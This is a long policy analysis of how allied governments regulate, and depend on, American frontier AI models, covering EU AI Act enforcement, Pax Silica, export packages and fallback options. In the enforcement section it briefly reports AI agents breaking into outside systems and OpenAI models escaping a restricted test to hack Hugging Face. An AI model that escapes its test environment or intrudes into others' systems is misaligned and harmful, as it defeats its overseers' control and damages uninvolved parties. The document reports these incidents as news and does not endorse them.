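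Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet the underlying duties either way. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that a developer can sign the code or comply with the substance of its three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security) in another way. Under the safety chapter, the developer sends the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time of release and reports serious incidents within deadlines as short as two days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

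Countries outside the EU may benefit from this too, unless developers can cheaply keep one standard for Europe and another for everyone else. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. EU privacy law spread abroad because companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. By contrast, an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for European customers. Others reply that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much.

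Both arguments are probably right about different parts of the law. If a developer trains a model to refuse help with weapons because of the code, users in Tokyo get the same model, but the Japanese government does not get the risk report sent to Brussels. The Act lets the Commission share confidential material with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that protects its confidentiality. Such agreements with Britain, Japan and Canada would be a fairly easy way to get more from the EU's powers.

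### Legal power over a model that nobody in Brussels has seen

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It has had four main powers over these developers since 2 August 2026, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists by article:

- Article 91: demand documents and information.
- Article 92: evaluate a model and, where necessary, obtain access to it.
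- Article 93: order the developer to take corrective measures.
- Article 101: impose fines.

A later amendment to the Act postponed many of its rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 or August 2028 but left these powers in place.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, and the Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September. They went to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The questions covered safety and security as well as copyright, and developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. A misleading answer can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

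On 11 September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

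The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act are weaker before a model is released, the stage that matters most for dangerous capabilities. The Act generally exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market, so Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, seems to overstate those powers in writing that the Commission can evaluate models before release. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. The exemption made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the breach, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, but Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the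 EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post.

Models that a developer keeps out of Europe are even harder for the AI Office to examine. The Office had its full powers when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September, but the Act does not cover a model that nobody supplies in the EU. The Commission might have gained access through the public Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model. Article 92 concerns access to the model, so the Commission could argue that it may examine that underlying model with the safeguards off. Anthropic could answer that the restricted version is legally a separate model. Nobody is known to have tested either argument, and ENISA got the older Mythos 5 by negotiation.

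The AI Office's safety unit also has only about 40 people to oversee more than 30 developers. The office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, but it still needs staff who can judge their findings. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

### If a developer answers that US law forbids disclosure

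The AI Office could ask an American company for the results of its cyber tests and for access to a model without safeguards, and the company could reply that the US Commerce Department has forbidden it to release either to foreigners. No developer is publicly known to have given this answer, but the June letter shows how quickly such a ban could take effect.

The AI Act has no general exception for foreign prohibitions. American law is similar. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not remove an American judge's power to order its disclosure. So the Commission could still fine a company that cites a foreign prohibition, although it would have to consider proportionality before setting a fine.

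The Commission could begin by asking exactly what the prohibition covers. Weights and source code are the clearest cases of controlled technology, followed closely by detailed instructions for training the model. A summary of test results is much less likely to be covered, unless it explains how to carry out an attack. Whether remote access is covered is disputed, as the June letter showed. Results from the NSA's secret benchmark raise a separate issue, since a company that passed on classified information could face prosecution. A company's general claim that "US law forbids it" may therefore be true of only some of the material.

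The company could then apply for an American licence to answer the Commission's request. The Commission could also narrow the request, or appoint American experts to test the model in the United States. The last option would avoid sending the model to a foreigner, although the experts' report to Brussels might still need a licence.

If the talks failed, the Commission could fine the company up to €1.5 billion, assuming a worldwide turnover of €50 billion. But executives who wilfully break American export law can go to prison, so they would probably accept the fine rather than break that law.

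The remaining option is to restrict the model or remove it from the European market. This would put pressure on a company that earns a lot in Europe, and perhaps through it on Washington. It would also cut European hospitals and companies off from the model, much as Lutnick's letter did. The threat would have no effect if Washington had already barred foreigners from the model. The Commission's powers are therefore most useful against a developer that wants to keep selling in Europe and whose government will let it answer.

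### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most allied governments have much weaker powers than the Commission. The study by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed account of what they have adopted. Seven of its twenty jurisdictions are close American allies: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The others include the EU itself, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, so the study's totals cover more than the allies.

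Five researchers read laws, official guidance and national strategies between 8 June and 30 July 2026, working from the original texts and ignoring summaries and news reports. They looked for provisions in four areas:

1. assessing risks to a whole sector or society;
2. evaluating models, or checking claims about them;
3. banning certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
4. reporting serious incidents.

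The researchers counted a text only if it defined a class of general-purpose AI or responded to a risk specific to such models, so passing mentions of generative AI were excluded. They recorded an area as absent only after completing a predefined search, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. Gaps in the data are therefore more informative than in most policy trackers, where a blank can mean that nobody searched.

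Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven have provisions in all four, but only five have more than one in each. Most of the provisions are not binding, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The careful definitions are mostly in guidance and strategies, which have the least legal effect.

Governments have largely assigned AI oversight to existing bodies. Four in five of the institutions in the study had their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern, and incident reports often go through channels built for other purposes. Bans on particular uses of AI are nearly four times as common as bans on capabilities. Use bans suit a regulator that can punish a local bank or hospital but not a developer in California, though the regulator usually has to wait until someone misuses the model before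 it can act.

Even binding rules can be weak. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks, but the maximum fine for defying an order to correct a breach is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. Outside the circle of American allies, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for companies that supply AI.

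The study counts each section of a text as one provision, so a government that writes long guidance can score higher than one with a short, strict law. It also leaves out defence and national security, because governments often do not publish those rules. Allies may have private arrangements with Washington that a count of public provisions would miss.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments can close some gaps at home before any international agreement on which capabilities to ban. They also cite a sceptic, Anton Leicht, who argues that foreign rules will not constrain American developers and that these countries should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. The study's findings give Leicht some support, since most of the existing rules cover how AI is used. But a health ministry cannot learn what an untested model can do by regulating how hospitals use it. Someone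 has to examine the model, and in the study only the EU legally requires developers to do this.

### Britain's compact and the White House accord

The disagreement over common rules became public at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. Trump told the General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he now calls "super intelligence". Hours later, Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham said the standards should secure the "transparency and access" that countries need to prepare, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026).

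Norway and Finland had launched their own initiative for international control of AI a day earlier. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports that more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. The EU supports their idea of an international body to monitor AI safety, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said the bloc will keep seeking global rules despite American opposition.

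A week after the speeches, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories for the companies were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord expects of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

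1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

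The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open whether its terms will become law, but it creates no legal duty now. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

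Burnham gave more detail on the British plan on 30 November, before a committee of senior members of Parliament. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", and *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. Finally, AI should serve purposes such as medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

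The accord and the compact share much, including outside checks on developers, but they differ most over who learns the results. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board, and an allied government learns only what the company chooses to disclose. The compact would give governments and the public a claim to know about the risks. The AI Act already gives the Commission such a claim in law.

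Neither text, as reported, promises that allies will be able to use a model. "Access" in Burnham's September speech could have meant access for testers, defenders or both, and the word does not appear in the November list. The guardrail on bad actors could even give a producer state another reason to restrict exports.

### The case for common rules and the American objection

AISI's leaders provided much of the British argument in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November. They wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. They were particularly worried about companies using AI to develop its successors. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' use in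 September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

If that is right, a country cannot protect itself with domestic rules alone, because a dangerous model can harm people far from where its developer trained it. Competition is also a problem, because a company that delays a model for another month of tests may lose customers to one that does not. A common rule removes much of that disadvantage if it covers all the serious competitors. Shared testing standards could also let a developer satisfy several governments with one set of tests.

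The United States objects partly because the White House is wary of any measure that could let Chinese companies gain on American ones. It also opposes international regulation, which it says slows innovation. Trump has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence as a "hoax", so he sees less benefit in regulating it.

The complaint that foreign rules burden American firms has some merit. A threshold based on training computation catches mostly American companies, because they train most of the largest models. The AI Act applies equally to Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, but the Commission can more easily collect a fine from a company with offices and large revenues in the EU than from a Beijing company that publishes its weights and earns little in the EU. The US government has also threatened tariffs over the EU's digital rules.

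The burden is easy to exaggerate, however. The six companies have agreed with Trump to test their models and bring in outside evaluators, which is much of what the EU's safety rules require. The additional cost comes mainly from reporting to a foreign regulator and the risk of fines, and it is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Virkkunen argues that good regulation also builds the trust that innovation depends on. This is plausible for a bank choosing an AI supplier, but much harder to show for the industry as a whole.

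Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. The weakness of this approach is that Washington could delay the British law by holding up the agreement. Burnham may still think the approach worthwhile, because a unilateral law could put AISI's access to American models at risk.

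Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block the compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) relays Politico's account of internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Britain could fall back on a smaller group of willing countries, which could agree on common tests, share results and report incidents to one another without US agreement. They would still need to ask for permission to test any model that an American company keeps on its own servers.

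## Supply-chain pacts and American export packages

Allies that cannot compel access to American models can try to bargain for it. The United States asks its partners to align their supply chains and security rules with its own, keep sensitive technology away from China, and buy American products. In return, partners expect chips, cloud services and frontier models.

Two programmes deliver most of this offer. Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that coordinates on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. Its founding members signed a declaration in December 2025, and ten governments signed another in November 2026. The American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department runs, helps American companies sell complete AI systems abroad.

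Governments have written down the partners' side of the bargain more fully than the American side:

| Part of the bargain | Where it is written | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Partners protect sensitive technology and infrastructure | Both Pax Silica declarations | Political commitment with no legal force |
| The EU can buy advanced American chips | EU-US joint statement of August 2025 | Washington will "endeavour to facilitate" sales once EU security rules match its own |
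| Partners get the "full stack" of AI technology | Pax Silica's founding declaration | Signatories "will endeavor to provide access" |
| Help with financing and export licences | Terms of the exports programme | At Commerce's discretion, and for companies rather than governments |
| Continued use of frontier models | Nowhere as a promise | Only expected |

### What Pax Silica's founders signed

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed Pax Silica at its launch, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026 and India in February. The Netherlands at first stayed out, a notable absence given its importance in chipmaking, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*.

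The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* covers everything from refining minerals to software, and lists "frontier foundation models" among the fields in which members should work together. It commits the signatories only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, and does not define a trusted partner. The signatories also agree on the importance of protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access". Frontier models fall under both provisions, and the declaration has no rule for deciding which takes priority.

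Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia had been members for six months when Lutnick's letter cut off their citizens in June 2026, and none of them got an exemption.

### Europe joins while the models are offline

EU governments agreed in early June to let the European Commission sign the declaration on the bloc's behalf. France in particular had wanted assurances first, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*. Some governments feared that Washington would use the group to divide them. The Commission therefore promised to consult them regularly, and said the declaration was not legally binding and left the EU free to regulate as it chose.

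The Commission also planned to ask the United States to confirm that the EU could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. It regarded the joint statement of August 2025 as a guarantee of this, although the wording, "endeavour to facilitate", is weaker than a guarantee. The Commission's reported conditions did not mention models. That was understandable in early June, because no government had yet cut off access to a commercial model in this way.

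Lutnick sent the letter a few days later. The Commission went ahead anyway, and on 23 June a senior official travelled to the United States to sign the Pax Silica declaration, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). Fable 5 was still offline everywhere. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a way to strengthen chip supply chains, create business for European companies and contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty.

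Signing had little downside for the EU, since the text is not binding, and staying out would not have restored access to the models. But the Commission gave up a chance to bargain while Washington wanted something from it. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France had described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

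That week, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece announced that they were taking part in Pax Silica, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads it, said that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would join too. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

Washington also used the summit to promote its views on regulation. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, committing to pro-growth policies over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In August, the State Department prepared a letter telling these countries to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's competing framework, ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports. A country that had signed to attract investment thus faced a demand about its relations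 with China.

The funding is less certain than the diplomatic agreements. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. In August it offered up to $50 million in a call for bids on a "Silicon Highway", a system to verify and speed up cargo that would start in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent. The public listing for the Panama project showed estimated total funding of $0, though that may be a clerical discrepancy.

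### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 Helberg gathered members in San Francisco to sign the Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's list, published in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), has ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, gives the same ten. Early reports miscounted them. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) followed the Financial Times in counting nine, and the list that the Thai news agency InfoQuest took from the same newspaper omitted Singapore.

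These are the seven founders and three early joiners. No EU country is among them, partly for procedural reasons. Member states authorised the Commission to negotiate only on 11 November, and it did not get authority to sign in time for the ceremony, according to ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times and Euronews. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign within days. No later signature was publicly known by early December.

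The delay also reflected disagreement over the text. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) describes an American plan to turn a supply-chain group into a wider economic security pact, and European worries about vague definitions and the EU's freedom to regulate. In the final text, "sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials, knowledge and the means of making them, and "critical infrastructure" ranges from ports and energy networks to digital platforms. Some European governments wanted objective criteria because Washington could otherwise cite almost any product when asking allies for new restrictions.

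The two sides also argued about what to call the technology. The administration wanted to use Trump's term, "Super Intelligence" or SI, and the EU wanted to make clear that this meant artificial intelligence, the term its laws use. A footnote now states that the two terms mean the same thing for some participants. The wording matters to the Commission because it has to apply the AI Act, which never mentions super intelligence.

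The declaration proposes five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation across the AI supply chain;
- "safe harbours" and secure supply-chain hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The groups are meant to put shared aims into practice, but they have no reported power to settle disputes or approve exports. According to ifeng, the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding limits on exports to China. Each government still makes its own rules. The day after the signing, Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported an American rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

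No signatory obtained a promise of access to models. According to the State Department, the signatories stressed the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and of diversified supply chains that let countries keep access to critical technologies. A British diplomat could quote these phrases if Washington cut off another model, but they name no model, set no notice period and provide no remedy. They are, if anything, weaker than the founding declaration's promise to try, and a producer state would have more to quote in reply because the passages on protection are longer.

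### China's objection and the timing

China's foreign ministry responded on 16 November that AI is the common property of humanity and that countries should not divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

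The declaration's language about economic coercion, non-market practices and illicit transfers is almost certainly aimed at China, though it does not name the country. Beijing is right that the group is exclusive, but its own restrictions on rare earth exports weaken its complaint, since dependence on those exports is one of the reasons the group formed. Ding Chun, a European studies scholar at Fudan University quoted by Tao, objects on more practical grounds that Europe could become subject to American rules that apply abroad and come under pressure to buy more American products. French critics of Pax Silica have much the same concern.

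The signing took place four days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The date may simply have suited Helberg's retreat, but it also let Trump arrive with new evidence that American partners were supporting Washington. Allies risk tightening their own controls, annoying China, their largest customer for many goods, and then seeing the United States relax its controls in a deal with Beijing. The declaration doesn't rule this out, because it sets no binding limits on anyone's exports.

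### What an export package contains

The exports programme grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aimed to keep other countries from turning to Chinese technology. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin think tank, describes the "full-stack" packages on offer, which combine hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, AI models, cybersecurity measures and applications for particular uses. A health ministry could in principle buy the chips, the data centre, the model and the software for its hospitals from one group of companies.

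Consortia of companies apply to the Commerce Department. At least 51 percent of the value of a package's hardware should be American, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. No member may be from China or another "country of concern", and no package may include an open-weight model from these countries. Consortia that Commerce selects can get help with financing, preferential treatment for export licences, and support from American diplomats in winning contracts.

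Allied companies may take part in the packages, but mostly as suppliers of secondary components. The Commerce Department can exempt a "national champion" so that it can lead on models or hardware, but only in its own country. Mistral could provide the model for a package sold in France, with American companies supplying most of what the model runs on, but it could not lead on the model for a similar package in Kenya. The exemption therefore would not give Mistral the foreign sales that might pay for a better model.

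Commerce received 78 applications between April and June 2026. David Fogel, a department official, said this was three times what the department had expected (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). Former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected. Neither side published the original estimate. The number of applications measures how keen American companies are to sell, but it is weak evidence of whether foreign governments want to buy.

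*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department picked the 33 consortia in November for the programme, now called American SI Exports. Selection brings priority reviews of export licences. It does not guarantee assistance, which federal rules make conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026). Companies could apply to pursue specific foreign deals only from 30 November, the Chinese news service Cailian Press reports. Given that date, it is unsurprising that nobody has announced a sale under the programme in the sixteen months since the White House proposed it.

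Even a long list of sales might not show that the export program is working. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. American AI companies already have customers all over the world, and government approval of an existing sale would change nothing for the buyer.

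### Did the June withdrawal undercut the programme?

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that a government can't persuade the world to build on American AI while refusing foreigners its best models. The withdrawal of the models gave allies a reason to see dependence on American AI as dangerous just as Washington was asking them to deepen it. Virkkunen called the withdrawal "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry counts 46 countries already putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects.

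Kerry saw something similar as acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. President Obama told Americans that the surveillance of internet traffic did not apply to US citizens, and people elsewhere took this to mean that it applied to them. Customers began looking for European suppliers and data centres, and the EU's highest court later struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. The distrust lasted even though the Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners.

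The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Kerry draws, which is that distrust changed European laws much faster than it changed purchases. Europeans did become more suspicious after 2013, and their courts and regulators acted on that suspicion. But Europeans also kept buying American cloud services, which still dominate the European market.

Nobody in the administration seems to have answered Kerry directly. GPPi makes the best available counterargument, which is that the United States gains from exporting unrestricted AI even if it keeps frontier models to itself. A tax office does not need Mythos 5 to sort its letters. As long as American companies are ahead, any administration can also offer access to the best models as a reward and withhold it as a punishment. GPPi suggests that Washington might make restricted technology available only to countries that buy the rest of the American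 stack.

Buyers cannot tell in advance which models will stay unrestricted. Fable 5 was on general sale when Commerce cut it off. A government buying a data centre expects to use it for years and will want to know whether the models that run on it will still be available in the third year. The programme's published terms offer the seller many kinds of help but do not assure the buyer that the models will stay available.

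### The Emirati bargain

The United Arab Emirates negotiated separately and went further than most allies. Its main AI company, G42, once used equipment from China's Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that chips or know-how would leak to China through G42. In late 2023 the company said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and its investment arm then sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the two companies gave both governments binding security assurances.

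Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, agreed a wider partnership in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The Emirates undertook to:

- align its national security rules with American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology;
- invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates;
- let American companies operate data centres on G42's planned campus.

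In exchange, the UAE would get far more advanced chips than American rules had previously allowed. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement allowed for 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The licences came more slowly. The Commerce Department let Microsoft ship more chips to its own Emirati data centres in September 2025. In November it authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. That is about a third of G42's yearly share under the reported plan.

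The limits on China apply to AI infrastructure, and the Emirates has kept its wider trade with Beijing. Even so, it made public concessions, replacing equipment and selling investments before the large chip orders arrived. Washington kept control of the timing because each shipment needed its permission.

The Emirates' chips are a durable gain, since a data centre near Abu Dhabi can keep running them if relations sour, although the American company operating them may have to obey an American order. Access to models was less secure. Lutnick's letter applied even to the Emirates, which had rearranged their AI industry to satisfy Washington. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios afterwards that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that they apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

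### What allies hold in return

Washington needs its partners too, which is why it created Pax Silica. Helberg told the Financial Times that chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries. The allies' main assets differ in how quickly their loss would hurt the United States, and in who would suffer first at home:

| Asset | How soon Washington would probably feel its loss | Who would pay at home |
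|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography: ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns | Years for new factories, months if ASML stopped servicing existing machines | ASML and its suppliers |
| Japanese materials: companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka make most of the light-sensitive coatings for advanced chips | Weeks or months, as stocks ran out | Chemical companies, and Japan's own chipmakers |
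| Korean memory: SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips | Weeks or months | The country's largest exporters |
| Customers for American AI | Soon, in developers' revenue | Users who lose the service |
| Gulf money, land and energy | Months or years | Investors with projects under way |

A coalition of these countries could in theory stop the production of advanced AI chips, but using that power against the United States would be much harder.

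ASML sells many of its most advanced machines to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A Dutch ban aimed at the United States would hurt Taiwan first, then everyone who buys those chips, including Europeans. The United States could also retaliate by restricting the same machines, because ASML builds their light sources in California and American export law can cover foreign machines that contain American parts. The Dutch government has restricted sales of chipmaking tools before, but those were sales to China, and it acted alongside the United States.

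Another problem is that Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 within hours, whereas an embargo on lithography machines might take a year to matter. By then, the model in dispute would probably be obsolete, and the ally that imposed the embargo would have spent months at odds with its main military protector. Faster measures, such as withholding memory chips, would immediately hurt Korean companies and give American buyers a reason to switch to Micron, the American producer.

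The costs and benefits also fall on different governments. If the Netherlands forced Washington to restore access for everyone, Germany and Japan would gain as much as the Dutch without losing any sales. Each country has reason to wait for another to act, or to negotiate privately, as allies did in June.

Foreign customers have only limited leverage over American controls. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. Use is a poor guide to revenue, since businesses pay far more than individuals and many individuals pay nothing. Still, foreign markets clearly matter to companies with large computing bills, and a threat to stop buying could get developers to lobby the White House. But that threat, like the European Commission's power to bar a model from Europe, has little force once Washington has banned the sales itself.

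Allies can use these assets more easily before they commit themselves than after a cut-off. The Commission's request about chips in June was a modest attempt to do so. The San Francisco Declaration gave the Europeans another chance. American officials wanted the Netherlands and Germany to sign, so the Europeans could ask for terms on models without threatening to stop shipments. Their reported demands in November were about definitions, terminology and regulatory freedom.

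## What allies can do to reduce their dependence

Allies could withhold chipmaking machines or memory chips, but this would take weeks or months to put pressure on Washington, and a hospital that loses access to its AI model needs another one the same day. Allied governments are therefore paying for AI capacity of their own. They usually call the aim AI sovereignty, meaning control over the training, running, data or oversight of the AI a state uses. The options vary enormously in price, and even the most expensive leaves a state partly dependent on other countries.

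| Option | Rough cost | Protects against | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | A second contract, plus adapting and testing software | Failure of one company, or an order against it | An order covering all American developers |
| Stored open weights and hardware to run them | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of any foreign AI service | Foreign chips and future releases |
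| Pooled regional computing | $3 billion to $5 billion for each site with 100,000 chips | Too little computing power at home, or a foreign cloud company cutting off service | Foreign chips, and partners' agreement on who uses them |
| National models | Under $10 million to adapt an existing model, far more to train a large one | Poor service in local languages, and an end to foreign open-weight releases if the ally can train its own | Usually a foreign base model, and foreign chips |
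| Training at the frontier | Hundreds of millions of dollars for each model, plus the data centres | Loss of access to the best models | Foreign chips and chipmaking equipment |

Most of these costs come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who say their figures for stored and adapted models indicate only orders of magnitude. They also recommend spending tens of millions of dollars a year on people who can test and operate models. Without such staff, a government can't tell whether its fallback is good enough.

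### Several suppliers

A ministry can begin by making sure its software works with models from more than one company. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, keeping an open-weight model as a fallback, and regularly practising the switch to it.

Access to a second developer's models would have helped in June 2026, because Lutnick's letter covered only two Anthropic models and OpenAI's models stayed available. Businesses that used Fable 5 through the large cloud platforms lost it at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, so buying the same model through two cloud companies would not have helped.

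Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the company IO, says in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that firms had rarely stress-tested their dependence on AI suppliers because they had seen little reason to.

This protection is limited because the leading closed models all come from companies under American jurisdiction. Washington could not directly control a Chinese online service, but a ministry using it would have to send its documents to a company subject to Chinese law. For sensitive work, the practical way to use a Chinese model is to download it and run it domestically.

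### Stored weights and the machines to run them

A stored open-weight model keeps working no matter what its developer or either producer state later decides. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copy of the weights, because a website that distributes models can close as easily as an online service.

The hardware is the expensive part. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has about 140 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 of them, leaving no room to process requests. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run the model. A government serving many hospitals and ministries at once would need many such groups of chips, as well as power and staff.

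A government that already owns the chips can keep using them after a dispute with Washington, but it will eventually need replacements. Many projects meant to reduce dependence rely on a single American company, Nvidia, which supplies the main processors for 45 percent of the national infrastructure projects in the August 2026 update of CNAS's index. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives 52 percent, from an earlier edition of the index.

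A fallback also has to be good enough for the job. Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive cyber work does not need a frontier model, including sorting through network logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs to make first. They call a fallback that can do this work "a floor, not parity". In June the US government told its own national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems, which is close to what Woodward and Rogoyski recommend for allies.

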